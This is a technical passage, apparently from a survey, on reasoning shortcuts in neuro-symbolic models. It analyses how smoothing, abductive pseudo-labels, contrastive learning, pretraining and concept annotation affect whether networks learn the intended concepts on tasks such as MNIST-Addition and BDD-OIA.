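Yang and colleagues define the knowledge complexity D as the average number of concept vectors that contradict the label. In the running example there are C = 100 digit pairs, of which 90 contradict the sum 9 and 94 contradict the sum 5, so D = 92. D reaches its maximum, C − 1 = 99, when each label has a single explanation. They prove that when D is below this maximum, an unrestricted network can have zero label loss and an unlimited concept loss.

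Knowledge complexity is a coarser guide than the count of optimal maps, because it ignores which objects recur. The full MNIST-Addition dataset has D = 93.3, only slightly more than the running example, yet a shared reader has no shortcuts on the full dataset and 59 in the running example.

### Limiting the network's confidence

Concept smoothing prevents the network from becoming certain. In the version that Yang and colleagues analyse, the most probable concept vector for an input can be at most η times as probable as the least probable one. An engineer can approximate this with a temperature T, which divides the network's activations before they become probabilities:

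p(**c** | x) ∝ exp(a(**c**) / T).

If the highest and lowest activations differ by 4, the ratio between their probabilities is about 55 at T = 1 and 7.4 at T = 2. But the network can restore the old ratio by doubling its activations, so a firm limit on the ratio also requires bounding the activations. Penalising large activations is a softer alternative.

Yang and colleagues prove that under the ratio limit

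expected shortcut risk ≤ ½ ln(C − D) + ½ ln C + ln η.

The bound holds because no vector can be more than η times as probable as the true one. If n vectors imply the label, their total probability is at most nη times that of the true vector, so the risk for that input is at most ln n + ln η. A finite training set adds further terms to the bound, one of which shrinks as 1/√N for N examples, but more data doesn't reduce ln n or ln η.

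The bound is smallest at η = 1, when the network gives every concept vector the same probability and has learned nothing about the image, so a small bound doesn't mean the concepts are good. The intended map has zero risk if the network gives the intended concepts probability 1, but it can't do that at any finite η.

Smoothing also leaves mixture shortcuts available. As Marconato and colleagues point out, a half-and-half mixture of two vectors with the same label gives no vector a probability above 0.5, so a cap on confidence permits it. This mixture breaks the ratio limit, because all other vectors have probability zero, but a slightly softer one satisfies it. Take the XOR of two bits with true values (0,1) and η = 9:

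| Network's probabilities | (0,1), true | (1,0) | (0,0) and (1,1), each | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the true vector | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.83 |
| Favours both vectors with the right label | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

The mixture fits the label better. This always happens under the ratio limit if the network can represent any distribution over concept vectors, because the label loss is lowest when all the vectors that imply the label are equally probable. Smoothing then removes the deterministic shortcuts, but training on labels leads to a mixture instead of the true concepts.

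### Random pseudo-labels

Abductive learning replaces missing concept labels with guesses derived from the rules. Suppose the network reads a pair of digits with the sum 9 as (4,6). A reasoning program then performs abduction, which means inferring an explanation from an outcome. It finds the digit pairs that add up to 9 and chooses one as a pseudo-label, and the network trains on it as if it were a real concept label. The cycle repeats with the updated network. Because the network trains on one explanation at a time, the rules don't have to be differentiable. *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* points out that the probabilistic alternative must sum over all explanations, which is #P-hard in general.

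A distance function determines which explanation the program picks. The Hamming distance counts changed digits, so (4,5) and (3,6) are equally close to (4,6). Another option is to choose the explanation to which the network assigns the highest probability, but this can reinforce the network's mistakes. If the distance is always zero, the program picks an explanation at random.

Yang and colleagues prove that random choice has a lower shortcut risk than the summed loss of DeepProbLog, and conclude that abductive learning is less prone to shortcuts. The theorem does not compare random choice with other distance functions. It also supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because the risk is the concept loss minus the training loss. For the same network, the average loss over n random pseudo-labels exceeds the summed loss by at least ln n. The risk therefore falls by at least that amount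 even though the network's concepts are no better.

What a network can learn from random pseudo-labels depends on the data. In the running example, a 4 always appears with a 5, and a random explanation of their sum, 9, is equally likely to assign any digit to the 4, so the pseudo-labels contain no information about it. A network that reads both images together has the same problem on any dataset, because it fits random pseudo-labels best by giving all explanations of a label equal probability.

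A shared reader does better on the full MNIST-Addition dataset, where a 4 is paired with every digit and 4 is the only reading consistent with all the resulting sums. If all digit pairs are equally common, an image of a 4 gets the pseudo-label 4 about 14% of the time, only slightly more often than the next most common label, 3, at about 12%.

Yang and colleagues tested several distance functions on six versions of MNIST-Addition with decreasing knowledge complexity, and on BDD-OIA. The values are percentages of correct concepts:

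| Method | MNIST-Addition, easiest version | Hardest version | Average of six versions | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 22.9 | 2.8 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| Abduction, random choice | 82.2 | 31.6 | 54.0 | 77.0 |
| Abduction, Hamming distance | 80.6 | 19.5 | 51.8 | 76.9 |
| Abduction, network's own confidence | 89.6 | 4.0 | 58.0 | 78.5 |
| Abduction, confidence of a pre-trained network | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 85.1 |

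Choosing at random works better than relying on the network's confidence on the hardest version, where many consistent explanations can support an early mistake. But the results of random choice have a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points between runs on every version. Yang and colleagues attribute DeepProbLog's low score on the easiest version to unstable training, so its comparison with abduction partly reflects optimisation problems. On BDD-OIA the measure is accuracy, so a network can score well on a rare concept by never predicting it.

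Only the pre-trained network, which brings in knowledge of the concepts from outside the task, gives consistently good results. This agrees with another theorem in the paper, under which the bound on the shortcut risk is proportional to κ if the selection picks each wrong explanation with probability at most κ and the network is smooth or pre-trained. Yang and colleagues also combined random choice with label smoothing, which improved digit predictions mainly when knowledge complexity was high.

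### How abduction settles on an explanation

Some abductive methods average over all explanations instead of choosing one. Gao and Jiang (2026) analyse such a method in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, for yes-or-no concepts and fixed image features. An explanation here is a full set of concept labels for the training data that satisfies every rule. The method weights each explanation by its probability under the network and uses the weighted average as pseudo-labels. They prove that the resulting updates follow the gradient of a rescaled Semantic Loss, so this averaging doesn't change which concepts are optimal.

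The same paper also proves that a wrong explanation can become permanent. If every pair of explanations differs in at least two concept labels, the network keeps its current explanation once it assigns more than 50% probability to satisfying all the rules. This holds even if the optimiser is later changed, as long as the updates stay within the limits set in the proof.

Raising the weights to the power 1/τ, where τ is a temperature, makes them more even. An explanation attracts nearby networks if every rival differs from it in more than τ labels, but not if some rival differs in fewer. A high enough temperature therefore stops training from settling on any explanation, including the right one. As τ grows without limit, all explanations get equal weight, as in random choice.

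In Gao and Jiang's image experiments, the optimisers SGD and Adam led to different explanations of the same labels. Some runs also ended with wrong concepts even though only the true explanation satisfied every rule. These concepts violated some of the rules, so they were not shortcuts in the strict sense, but further training did not correct them.

### The minimax objective

A network can also settle on the trivial way to satisfy a rule "if P, then Q", which is to make P false. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, rewrite the rule as "not P, or Q" and give each half an adjustable weight:

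cost = min over w of [w S(not P) + (1 − w) S(Q)], with w between 0 and 1.

S measures how far a condition is from being satisfied. Training adjusts w together with the network, so while both weights are positive, the network is trained to make Q true as well as to make P false. For conditions joined by "and", training instead adjusts the weights to raise the loss, which puts more weight on the condition furthest from being satisfied. The objective is called minimax because it combines this maximization with minimization over the network and w.

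Li and colleagues tested it on the task with unlabelled 6s and rotated 9s that Takemura and Inoue also used. The network recognised 97.7% of the 6s, compared with none when the rule was added in five other ways. It also recognised 75.2% of the 6s in USPS, a different collection of handwritten digits.

This test is easier than most shortcut problems because the other nine digits had labels, and the network could learn from them what a 9 looks like. Li and colleagues also prove that the loss is zero exactly when the rule holds, however the network satisfies it, so the objective leaves the set of optimal maps unchanged. Marconato and colleagues object that spreading probability over the ways to satisfy a rule also gives probability to wrong concepts. For a frame with a pedestrian and no red light, three concept vectors satisfy the rule for "stop", and two of them contain a red light that isn't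 there.

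## Contrastive learning and pretrained networks

Like reconstruction, contrastive learning penalises a network for reading different digits as the same one, but it needs no decoder because it compares the predictions for different images. An engineer can also start from a network that already distinguishes the concepts because it was trained on other data or on a few concept labels.

### The contrastive loss on one batch

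The training program makes two altered copies, or views, of each image, for example by shifting it or rotating it slightly. Two views of the same image form a positive pair and should give the same concepts. Views of different images form negative pairs and should give different concepts. A common loss for this is InfoNCE, which for image i in a batch of N images is

Lᵢ = −log [exp(s(pᵢ, pᵢ′) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(pᵢ, pⱼ′) / τ)], summed over all images j in the batch.

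The concept probabilities for the two views are pᵢ and pᵢ′, s measures how similar they are, and the temperature τ sets how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. If s is the dot product, it equals 1 when the network confidently predicts the same value for both views and 0 when it confidently predicts different values.

In a batch with one image of each digit in the running example and τ = 0.5, a matching pair adds e² ≈ 7.39 to the sum, and any other pair adds 1. Under the intended map, the image of a 5 matches only its own second view, so its loss is −log(7.39 / 10.39) = 0.34. The collapsing shortcut maps both 5 and 2 to 4, so the 5 also matches the 2, and the loss for the 5 rises to −log(7.39 / 16.78) = 0.82.

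| Network | Loss for the images of 4, 5, 3, 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Intended map | 0.34, 0.34, 0.34, 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Collapsing shortcut | 0.34, 0.82, 0.34, 0.82 | 0.58 |
| One-to-one shortcut | 0.34, 0.34, 0.34, 0.34 | 0.34 |
| All ten digits equally probable for every image | 1.39, 1.39, 1.39, 1.39 | 1.39 |

On this batch, the loss penalises the same 24 collapsing shortcuts as the entropy term. Unlike that term, it also penalises a network that is uncertain about every image. Like a decoder, it has to be applied to single digits rather than whole pairs to detect merged values.

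Marconato and colleagues describe contrastive learning as similar in effect to reconstruction but easier to implement and optimise. They note that it has no formal guarantee. Their overview lists no evaluation of it on the MNIST-Addition family, Kand-Logic or BDD-OIA.

### When the loss works against the concepts

The batch above is unusually favourable because no digit appears twice. In a batch of 64 images with all ten digits equally common, each image has on average about six others showing the same digit. The loss treats those others as negatives and pushes their readings away from that image's reading, although the readings should agree.

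Suppose the four images in a batch come from two (4,5) pairs. With the intended readings, each image has the same reading as one other image, so the average loss is 0.82. A network that reads both images of a pair together can read the first pair as (4,5) and the second as (3,6). Both sums are still 9, but all four readings differ, so the loss falls to 0.34. A shared reader can't easily do this. If it read some 4s as 3 and some 5s as 6 based on their handwriting, many pairs would get the wrong sum.

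Driving frames have the same problem, because two binary concepts allow only four combinations. In the earlier example, 50% of the frames contain only a red light. A network could wrongly predict a pedestrian as well as the red light in half of those frames, for instance wherever the road is wide. It would still stop correctly every time, and in a large batch its contrastive loss at τ = 0.5 would be about 0.24 lower than with the right concepts.

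Altering the images can also change the concepts they show. Marconato and colleagues warn that rotating a digit can turn it into a different one, such as a 6 into a 9. Converting a driving frame to greyscale removes the colour difference between red and green lights, cropping can cut out the only pedestrian, and mirroring swaps the left and right lanes. If the network has to predict the same concepts before and after such a change, it learns to ignore the property that the concept describes. An engineer therefore has to check each alteration against the list of concepts.

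### Grouping images and naming the groups

*Learning Symbolic Representations Through Joint GEnerative and DIscriminative Training* (Sansone and Manhaeve, 2023) introduces GEDI, a related method that doesn't use explicit negative pairs. GEDI trains a network to assign two views of an image to the same group and to use all groups equally often. Further loss terms make the features less redundant and train the network to model how probable each image is. The network can be trained on the rule and these terms together, without a separate pretraining stage.

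They tested GEDI on the three-image addition task from the DeepProbLog paper, in which a network tends to read every digit as 0. They measured both digit accuracy and normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 1 if the groups match the digits exactly, whatever their names. The table shows averages over five runs:

| Training examples | Rule only: accuracy / NMI | GEDI without the rule: accuracy / NMI | GEDI with the rule: accuracy / NMI |
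|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.28 | 0.25 / 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 / 0.00 | 0.09 / 0.47 | 0.52 / 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 / 0.00 | 0.17 / 0.68 | 0.98 / 0.97 |

Without the rule, the network learns to group the digits fairly well but has no information about which group is which digit. The rule provides that information and also improves the grouping.

This task suits GEDI, as it suited the entropy term, because the rule determines every digit once the other loss terms prevent the collapse to 0. The experiment doesn't test GEDI on a task with one-to-one shortcuts, where the rule allows wrong names. Like the entropy term, the requirement to use all groups equally causes difficulty when some concepts are rare.

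Grouping is harder with photographs. GEDI reached an NMI of 0.39 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and 0.41 on CIFAR-10, which contains ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Sansone and Manhaeve used small networks and no logical rules in these tests.

### What a pretrained network contributes

A concept extractor often consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a small concept layer, which turns the features into concept probabilities. Pretraining can help by providing features that separate the concepts and by starting training closer to the intended map.

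Good features make concepts easier to learn, but they don't remove shortcuts. Even if the features separate 2, 3, 4 and 5 perfectly, a concept layer can assign any digit value to each group. All 60 optimal maps of the running example remain possible, including those that merge digits.

The starting point can determine which of these maps training reaches. Suppose the task is the XOR of two bits, and a shared network gives the true value of each bit probability q. DeepProbLog then gives the correct label probability q² + (1 − q)², because two misreadings cancel out. This probability is lowest when q is one half, so training moves a network that starts at 55% towards the intended map and one that starts at 45% towards flipping every bit. Both maps remain optimal, so a good starting point helps only if q stays above one half during training.

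Different kinds of pretraining contribute different things:

| Pretraining | Features that separate concepts | Start near the intended map |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, on images alone | Often | No, because the groups have no names |
| On images with text | Often | Possible, if phrases such as "a red light" initialise the concept layer |
| On a few concept labels | Depends on the examples | Yes, if the network learns the labelled concepts |

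Another option is to pretrain on the task's own labels. In *Simple and Effective Transfer Learning for Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Daniele, Campari and colleagues (2024) first train an ordinary neural network to predict the final answer, then copy its encoder into the neuro-symbolic model and freeze it, so that the model only has to learn the concept layer. For a method that also learns its rules, this cut training on digit addition from 47.5 to 5.6 seconds, plus about 9 seconds for pretraining.

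Daniele and colleagues also report that training got stuck less often in poor local minima, and they suggest that their method could reduce shortcuts. But they mainly measured the accuracy of the final answers, which cannot reveal a shortcut.

Features learned from the labels may also lack distinctions that the labels don't require. A plot of the features from digit addition shows clearly separate groups for the digits, as expected when different digits lead to different sums. But a network that only has to decide between stop and go can treat pedestrians and red lights alike. If its encoder no longer distinguishes them, freezing the encoder makes the intended map impossible to learn.

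### The bound for pretraining

Yang and colleagues analyse pretraining by assuming that the network gives each wrong concept vector a probability of at most ε, on every input. They prove that the expected shortcut risk is then at most

½ ln(C − D) + γ,

where C is the number of concept vectors, D is the knowledge complexity, and γ approaches zero as ε does. In the running example C − D = 8, so the first term is 1.04 however small ε is.

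A direct calculation gives a much smaller value. If ε is 0.1%, the 99 wrong vectors together get at most 9.9% of the probability, leaving at least 90.1% for the true one. At most nine wrong vectors imply the correct label, so the risk is at most ln(1 + 0.009 / 0.901) ≈ 0.01. But this assumption already requires the network to read every input correctly, so the theorem doesn't explain how an imperfect pretrained network would lead training to the right concepts.

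The pretrained network in their MNIST experiments had a digit accuracy of only 38%, but using it as the starting point for abductive learning improved the results overall. The 98.6% concept accuracy reported earlier came instead from keeping the pretrained network fixed and using it to choose among the explanations of each label.

A weak network can probably do this well because the rules leave at most ten digit pairs for any sum, so it only has to favour the right pair often enough for its mistakes to average out over 30,000 training examples. The network is also fixed, so training cannot pull it towards a shortcut.

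### Starting from one labelled image per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tested pretraining as a baseline for their own method, which uses prototypes and is the subject of a later section. For MNIST-EvenOdd, they labelled one image of each digit and made more than 150 altered copies. They trained the concept extractor on these images until it converged, then trained the whole model on the sums. They also tried using the labelled images during the main training. The table shows concept F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten runs:

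| Use of the labelled digits | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| During the main training only | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Pretraining only | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pretraining and main training | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| One round of pretraining before every main training round | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.19 |

Pretraining alone helps all three methods but leaves many concepts wrong. With the Semantic Loss, the pretrained models predict 98% of the labels correctly but have a concept F1 of only 0.42, so pretraining did not reliably prevent shortcuts. The results also vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.25 to 0.28. Continuing to use the concept labels usually helps, presumably because they keep correcting the extractor when the sums alone would let it drift from the right concepts. The best way to use them depends on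 the method. Repeated pretraining gave the Semantic Loss its best result, but it gave Logic Tensor Networks their worst result among the strategies that use labelled digits.

On Kand-Logic, pretraining raised concept F1 to between 0.90 and 0.91 with all three methods when a detector found each figure and separate networks predicted its shape and colour. Pretrained models with one network for both properties reached only 0.56 to 0.58. Separate networks without pretraining reached 0.20 to 0.25, so the high scores required both pretraining and separate networks.

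Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute the strong results to the similarity of the figures. Nine labelled figures (one for each combination of shape and colour) and their altered copies cover most of what the network will see. The comparison with models that weren't pretrained provides less evidence about shortcuts, because those models predicted only about half of the yes-or-no labels correctly, so they had not learned the task at all.

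### Pretrained features for driving scenes

The BDD-OIA experiments already start from pretrained features. The models receive 2,048 numbers per frame from a Faster R-CNN object detector trained first on everyday photographs and then on driving scenes. Even with these features, DeepProbLog reached a concept F1 of only 0.08 in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's tests. Pretraining the concept extractor on 126 frames with all 21 concept labels did not help, giving a concept F1 of 0.05.

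Concept accuracy nevertheless rose from 62% to 82%. But the average concept appears in only about 12% of the training frames, so a model that never predicted any concept would be about 88% accurate on them. This also weakens the evidence from Yang and colleagues' fixed pretrained network, which scored 85.1% on the same measure.

Training on labels can also undo some of what a network learned from the annotated frames. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia added frames with only action labels, the concept F1 of a standard DeepProbLog model fell sharply, even though the model continued to train on the annotated frames.

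Neither group tested a self-supervised or image-and-text backbone on BDD-OIA, so their results don't show how well current vision models would do. A better backbone could distinguish more objects, but its predictions might still differ from the dataset's concept labels. BDD-OIA marks a person as present only if that person is the reason for stopping. In one frame, pedestrians are crossing the road but are labelled absent because the car is stopping for a red light, so a network that correctly recognised them would be marked wrong.

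## Why no label-free objective removes a one-to-one shortcut

In the running example, reconstruction with a shared decoder, the entropy term and the contrastive loss all penalise the same 24 collapsing shortcuts but none of the 35 one-to-one shortcuts. The reason applies to any loss that uses no concept labels and treats the concept values as interchangeable.

### The argument

Let f be an extractor that predicts the true concepts with certainty, and let α be a one-to-one shortcut. Renaming the outputs of f according to α gives a second extractor, f_α. With the one-to-one shortcut from the first table, for example, f_α outputs 3 for every image of a 4. Suppose training minimises

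L(f) + w R(f),

where L is the label loss, R is an extra loss and w is its weight.

1. Because α is a shortcut, β(α(**g**)) = β(**g**) for every **g** in the support. Both extractors therefore give every correct label probability 1, so L(f_α) = L(f) = 0.
2. If renaming the concepts does not change R, then R(f_α) = R(f).
3. The totals are equal for every weight w. If f minimises the total, so does f_α. If f does not minimise it, the objective favours some other extractor over the true concepts anyway.

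The second step has to hold for each loss:

| Loss | What it depends on | Why renaming does not change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction with a trainable decoder | How well the best decoder can redraw the image | A decoder that first undoes the renaming draws the same images |
| Entropy of the average prediction | The list of average probabilities | Renaming reorders the list, and entropy ignores the order |
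| Contrastive loss | How similar the predictions for two images are | Renaming both predictions in the same way keeps their similarity |

If each concept value has its own input unit, the decoder can undo the renaming just by swapping weights among those units. The extractor can swap the weights of its output units in the same way. Swapping doesn't change the overall size of the weights, so a penalty on large weights does not favour the true names either.

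The entropy row needs a qualification, because the entropy term can change when a shortcut renames whole concept vectors instead of the values of one concept. In the earlier driving example, where pedestrians are rarer than red lights, swapping the two concepts leaves the term at 0.27 because the concepts exchange entropies. But a network that also reports a red light in every frame with a pedestrian scores 0.28, and one that also reports a pedestrian in every frame with a red light scores 0.01. Both maps are one-to-one on these frames. The term distinguishes them from the correct map, but it is lowest for a wrong map.

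### Combining the losses

A weighted sum of losses that do not depend on names does not depend on them either, so combining such losses cannot remove a one-to-one shortcut. If the four digits in the running example are equally common, the intended map and the 35 one-to-one shortcuts all have an entropy term of 0.40 and, on the batch used earlier, a contrastive loss of 0.34. Other digit frequencies would change these values by the same amount for all 36 maps.

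Without the sums, the label-free losses would leave 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to give the four digits different values. The sums reduce this to 36, so everything the model learns about which digit is which comes from the sums.

In their longer 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues combined reconstruction with the entropy term on MNIST-EvenOdd. Concept F1 was 0.2 out of 100 with DeepProbLog, 0.1 with the Semantic Loss and 38.1 with Logic Tensor Networks. The only one-to-one shortcut in this task shifts every digit by five, which would give a score of zero. Some shortcuts that merge digits also get every digit wrong, so the scores don't show whether the two losses at least prevented merging.

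### How often training picks the right names

Sometimes the tie holds throughout training as well as at the optimum. For example, when the task is to compute the XOR of two bits, two networks that differ only in swapping 0 and 1 have the same loss, however uncertain their predictions are.

Suppose an engineer trains a shared network from random weights, then repeats the run with the same batches but swaps the starting weights of the two output units. The second run mirrors the first at every step and ends up reading each bit the opposite way. Both starting points are equally likely, so a run that learns the task has a 50% chance of reading the bits correctly.

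An experiment in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2026) fits this prediction. The network received two images of digits and had to predict whether exactly one was odd, with the parity of each digit as the concepts. In 11 of 20 runs, it learned to classify odd digits as even and even digits as odd. Its average confidence over all 20 runs was 98%.

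The running example has symmetries of the same kind. Swapping 4 with 5, 0 with 1 and 8 with 9 turns every pair that adds up to 9 or 5 into a pair with the same sum. Swapping 2 with 3 and 6 with 7 also works, as does making both sets of swaps. These three maps and the intended map are equally likely outcomes, so at most a quarter of runs from random weights can find the intended map, whichever of these losses the engineer adds. The other 32 maps have the same loss as the intended map only at the optimum, so training may reach some of them more often than others.

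### What breaks the tie

Concept labels, and rules that the renamed concepts would violate, can reliably rule out a one-to-one shortcut. Knowing how often each concept occurs helps in some cases. A preference built into the network is the least dependable option.

The argument does not apply to a renaming that the training labels contradict, because such a renaming is not a shortcut. A solver can check for these contradictions before training. Takemura and colleagues found that allowing only one-to-one maps removed every shortcut in two of their eight benchmark tasks, the arithmetic tasks MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math. In MNIST-Half, a loss that prevents the model from merging concepts would therefore in theory leave only the intended map.

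Concept labels refer to the values by name. The loss for an image of a 4 labelled as such is −log p(4 | x), which is zero under the intended map and grows without limit as the network becomes certain of any other value. In the running example, labelling one image of a 4 reduces the 36 maps to two, and then labelling one image of a 3 leaves only the intended map.

Known frequencies can also distinguish concepts, if the frequencies differ. Suppose an engineer knows that 10% of frames contain a pedestrian and 50% contain a red light, and adds a loss that compares the average predictions with these figures. A network that swaps the two concepts predicts a pedestrian in 50% of frames, so the loss penalises it.

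Frequencies can't separate concepts that are equally common. If the engineer in the running example knows that 2, 3, 4 and 5 each make up a quarter of the images, the network has to use exactly those four values. Four of the 36 maps do so, because the network can still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. Small differences in frequency are also hard to use. If 30% of frames contain a pedestrian and 32% a red light, the difference is smaller than the random variation between batches of 64 frames.

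The figures must also describe the training data. National traffic statistics may not match a dataset recorded in one city. An engineer who annotates a random sample of frames to measure the frequencies already has concept labels, which identify the concepts more directly than the frequencies do.

Finally, the decoder or the extractor may be biased towards one naming. A fixed decoder that always draws a 4 for the value 4 would rule out every renaming, because it cannot adapt to a different code, but that correspondence has to be built in, usually with labelled images. A pretrained extractor can start closer to the intended names, but the wrong names remain optimal, as in the earlier XOR calculation.

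If the model also learns its rules, extra tasks can no longer determine which name belongs to which concept, because the learned final layer can undo any renaming, just as a decoder can. Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) show that even with enough extra tasks to prevent all merging, every one-to-one map between concept vectors remains possible. They therefore define success for these models in a way that allows renaming. Under this definition, about 26 trillion (2! × 10! × 10!) combinations of concepts and rules for two digits count as equivalent to the intended one.

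### The link to unsupervised disentanglement

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves a related impossibility result for data generated from several independent factors, such as an object's size and position. A representation is disentangled if each of its parts corresponds to one factor. For any such factors, infinitely many other representations mix them but have exactly the same distribution. No method can therefore identify the right representation from unlabelled data without further assumptions about the data or the model.

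For example, if two independent factors have standard normal distributions, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables that each depend on both factors but are also independent and standard normal. A decoder can reverse the rotation before it draws the image, so the images are the same, as they are when a decoder reverses a renaming.

The two results concern different errors. Disentanglement in this sense allows the factors to appear in any order and on any scale, so a network that consistently reads 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 can be perfectly disentangled. Processing each digit separately, which is one of the theorem's further assumptions, prevents the network from mixing digits but does not ensure that it names each one correctly. A neuro-symbolic model also has rules and labels, which the theorem leaves out, and these can sometimes determine the correct names.

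### Interchangeable concepts as symmetry orbits

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf describe renamings with the mathematics of symmetry. If two renamings preserve every label, so does applying one after the other or reversing either. These label-preserving renamings therefore form a group, G. The orbit of a concept vector is the set of vectors that the renamings in G can turn it into, so we cannot use labels to tell the vectors in an orbit apart.

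The main test uses single images of the digits 0 to 5. The rules give 0 one label, 1 and 2 a second, and 3, 4 and 5 a third. The orbits are {0}, {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}, so G contains 1 × 2 × 6 = 12 renamings. The labels identify the 0 but allow any naming within each of the other two orbits.

Only one distribution over an orbit stays the same under every renaming in G, and that is the uniform one. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf therefore don't try to choose a name. They average a trained model's prediction over all the renamings:

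p̄(**c** | x) = (1/|G|) Σ p(g⁻¹(**c**) | x), summed over all g in G.

If the model is certain that an image shows a 2, the average gives 1 and 2 a probability of one half each. Label accuracy does not change, because probability only moves between concept vectors with the same label. When a task has several concepts, the average has to be taken over whole concept vectors. In the XOR task, it gives half the probability to the predicted pair of bits and half to the pair with both bits flipped, so the label stays certain. Averaging each bit separately would make the label uncertain.

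Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In the digit test, averaging reduced this error on the ambiguous digits from 0.588 to 0.013, while label accuracy stayed at 99.6%. In the parity task, the error fell from 0.539 to 0.013. Averaging ten separately trained models was unreliable in the parity task. One group of ten had an error of 0.589 and another had an error of 0.005, because only the second group happened to split evenly between the two namings.

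The method leaves the shortcut in place but makes the model's output show that 1 and 2 cannot be distinguished, which helps someone decide whether to trust a concept. It also depends on the right group. When Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf wrongly treated 0 as interchangeable with 1 and 2, the calibration error on the ambiguous digits was only 0.009, but label accuracy fell to 83.5%, so they recommend checking label accuracy on validation data.

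Orbits also leave out some shortcuts. Collapsing shortcuts merge concepts, which cannot be reversed, so they do not belong to the group. In MNIST-Half, only the identity renaming of the digits preserves the training labels, so every orbit has one member, yet the task has two collapsing shortcuts.

Gaps in the training data cause a similar problem, because Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf derive G from the rules. In the running example, only the identity preserves every sum, because of the pairs of equal digits, so a group derived from the rule for addition would change nothing. A model with one of the 35 one-to-one shortcuts would remain confidently wrong.

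### Naming the concepts after training

Label-free losses can still reduce the number of concept labels needed. If a network assigns a different value to each digit and reads every image of a digit the same way, it groups the images correctly and only the names are wrong. For the one-to-one shortcut in the running example, an engineer can look at one image for each predicted value and write down a translation: 3 means 4, 6 means 5, 1 means 3 and 4 means 2. With this translation and no further training, a 5 and a 3 give the correct sum of 8 instead of 7.

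Real networks make occasional mistakes, so a single labelled image per value may be misleading. With several labelled images per value, the engineer can count how often each prediction occurs with each true digit. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one translation with the highest total count. Bortolotti and colleagues use the same algorithm to match learned concepts to true ones in models trained with neither concept labels nor given rules. They call such concepts "anonymous" until someone matches them. The matching is exact if each learned concept corresponds to a single true concept.

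Translation fails if the network has merged values. The collapsing shortcut maps 2 and 5 to the same value, so no translation can separate them, and even the best one gets one of the four digits wrong.

It can also fail when the concepts are entangled, even if nothing is merged. The driving rule has six one-to-one optimal maps for a network that sees the whole image. One is the intended map. Another swaps pedestrians and red lights, and exchanging the two output names repairs it. In the other four, at least one output depends on both concepts. For example, a network might detect pedestrians correctly but report a red light exactly when only one of the two is present. Renaming the "red light" output would not make it correct.

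An engineer could instead translate whole concept vectors. The translation table has four entries for two binary concepts, but about two million for the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA, and each entry requires a labelled example. Renaming after training is therefore practical mainly when the network processes objects separately and each object has few possible values.

Low concept collapse does not show that translation will work. On MNIST-SumParity, Bortolotti and colleagues combined the entropy, reconstruction and contrastive losses in models that learn their rules. Contrastive learning made the models use more of the ten digit values, but the combination did not improve concept F1. Matching had already undone any renaming, so the predicted values must have mixed images of different digits, for instance by assigning some 4s and some 7s to the same value. An engineer can detect this by checking the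 translation on labelled images not used to choose it.

Values that never occur in the labelled images remain unnamed. If such a digit was also missing from training, as 7 is in the running example, the network may not assign it a consistent value that could be translated into the correct one.

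## Concept labels: how many are enough and which to buy

A concept label distinguishes the intended map from a one-to-one shortcut, which no label-free loss can do reliably. But someone has to label the images by hand, so engineers want to buy as few labels as possible.

### The loss and the maps that survive it

Suppose an annotator has marked the true values of some concepts in some training inputs. For each marked input x, training adds the term

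−Σ log p(cᵢ = gᵢ | x), summed over the marked concepts i,

to the label loss, multiplied by a weight w. The term is zero only if the network gives every marked concept its true value with probability one. In their longer 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues prove that the deterministic maps that minimise it are exactly those with

αᵢ(**g**) = gᵢ for every annotated combination **g** and every annotated concept i.

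The theorem assumes that each input determines its true concepts and that the annotations are correct, but it does not use the rules. A map that is optimal for both losses must also give the right label on every combination in the support, so the rules can determine some of the unannotated concepts.

### When the network reads everything together

In the two-concept driving task, three combinations of concept values imply "stop", and an unrestricted network can map each of them to any of the three. Annotating one combination fixes how the network maps it, but not how it maps the others. If n combinations imply a label and the annotator has labelled every concept in ν of them, the network can still map the n combinations in n^(n−ν) ways, or (n − ν)! if it must also reconstruct the input perfectly.

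| Combinations annotated | Optimal maps | Optimal maps, with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 6 |
| Pedestrian without red light | 9 | 2 |
| The same, plus red light without pedestrian | 3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

In the third row, the network is trained on annotated pedestrians and annotated red lights, but without reconstruction it can still misread a frame that contains both, because it can treat that frame as a separate case with its own output. Marconato and colleagues therefore say in their overview that ruling out every shortcut may, in the worst case, require annotating every possible combination of concepts.

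A combination of concepts needs no annotation if, under the rules, no other combination implies its label. In MNIST-Addition this is true only of (0,0) and (9,9), so the other 98 of the 100 digit pairs need an annotation. Annotating one digit per pair is enough, because the sum then gives the other.

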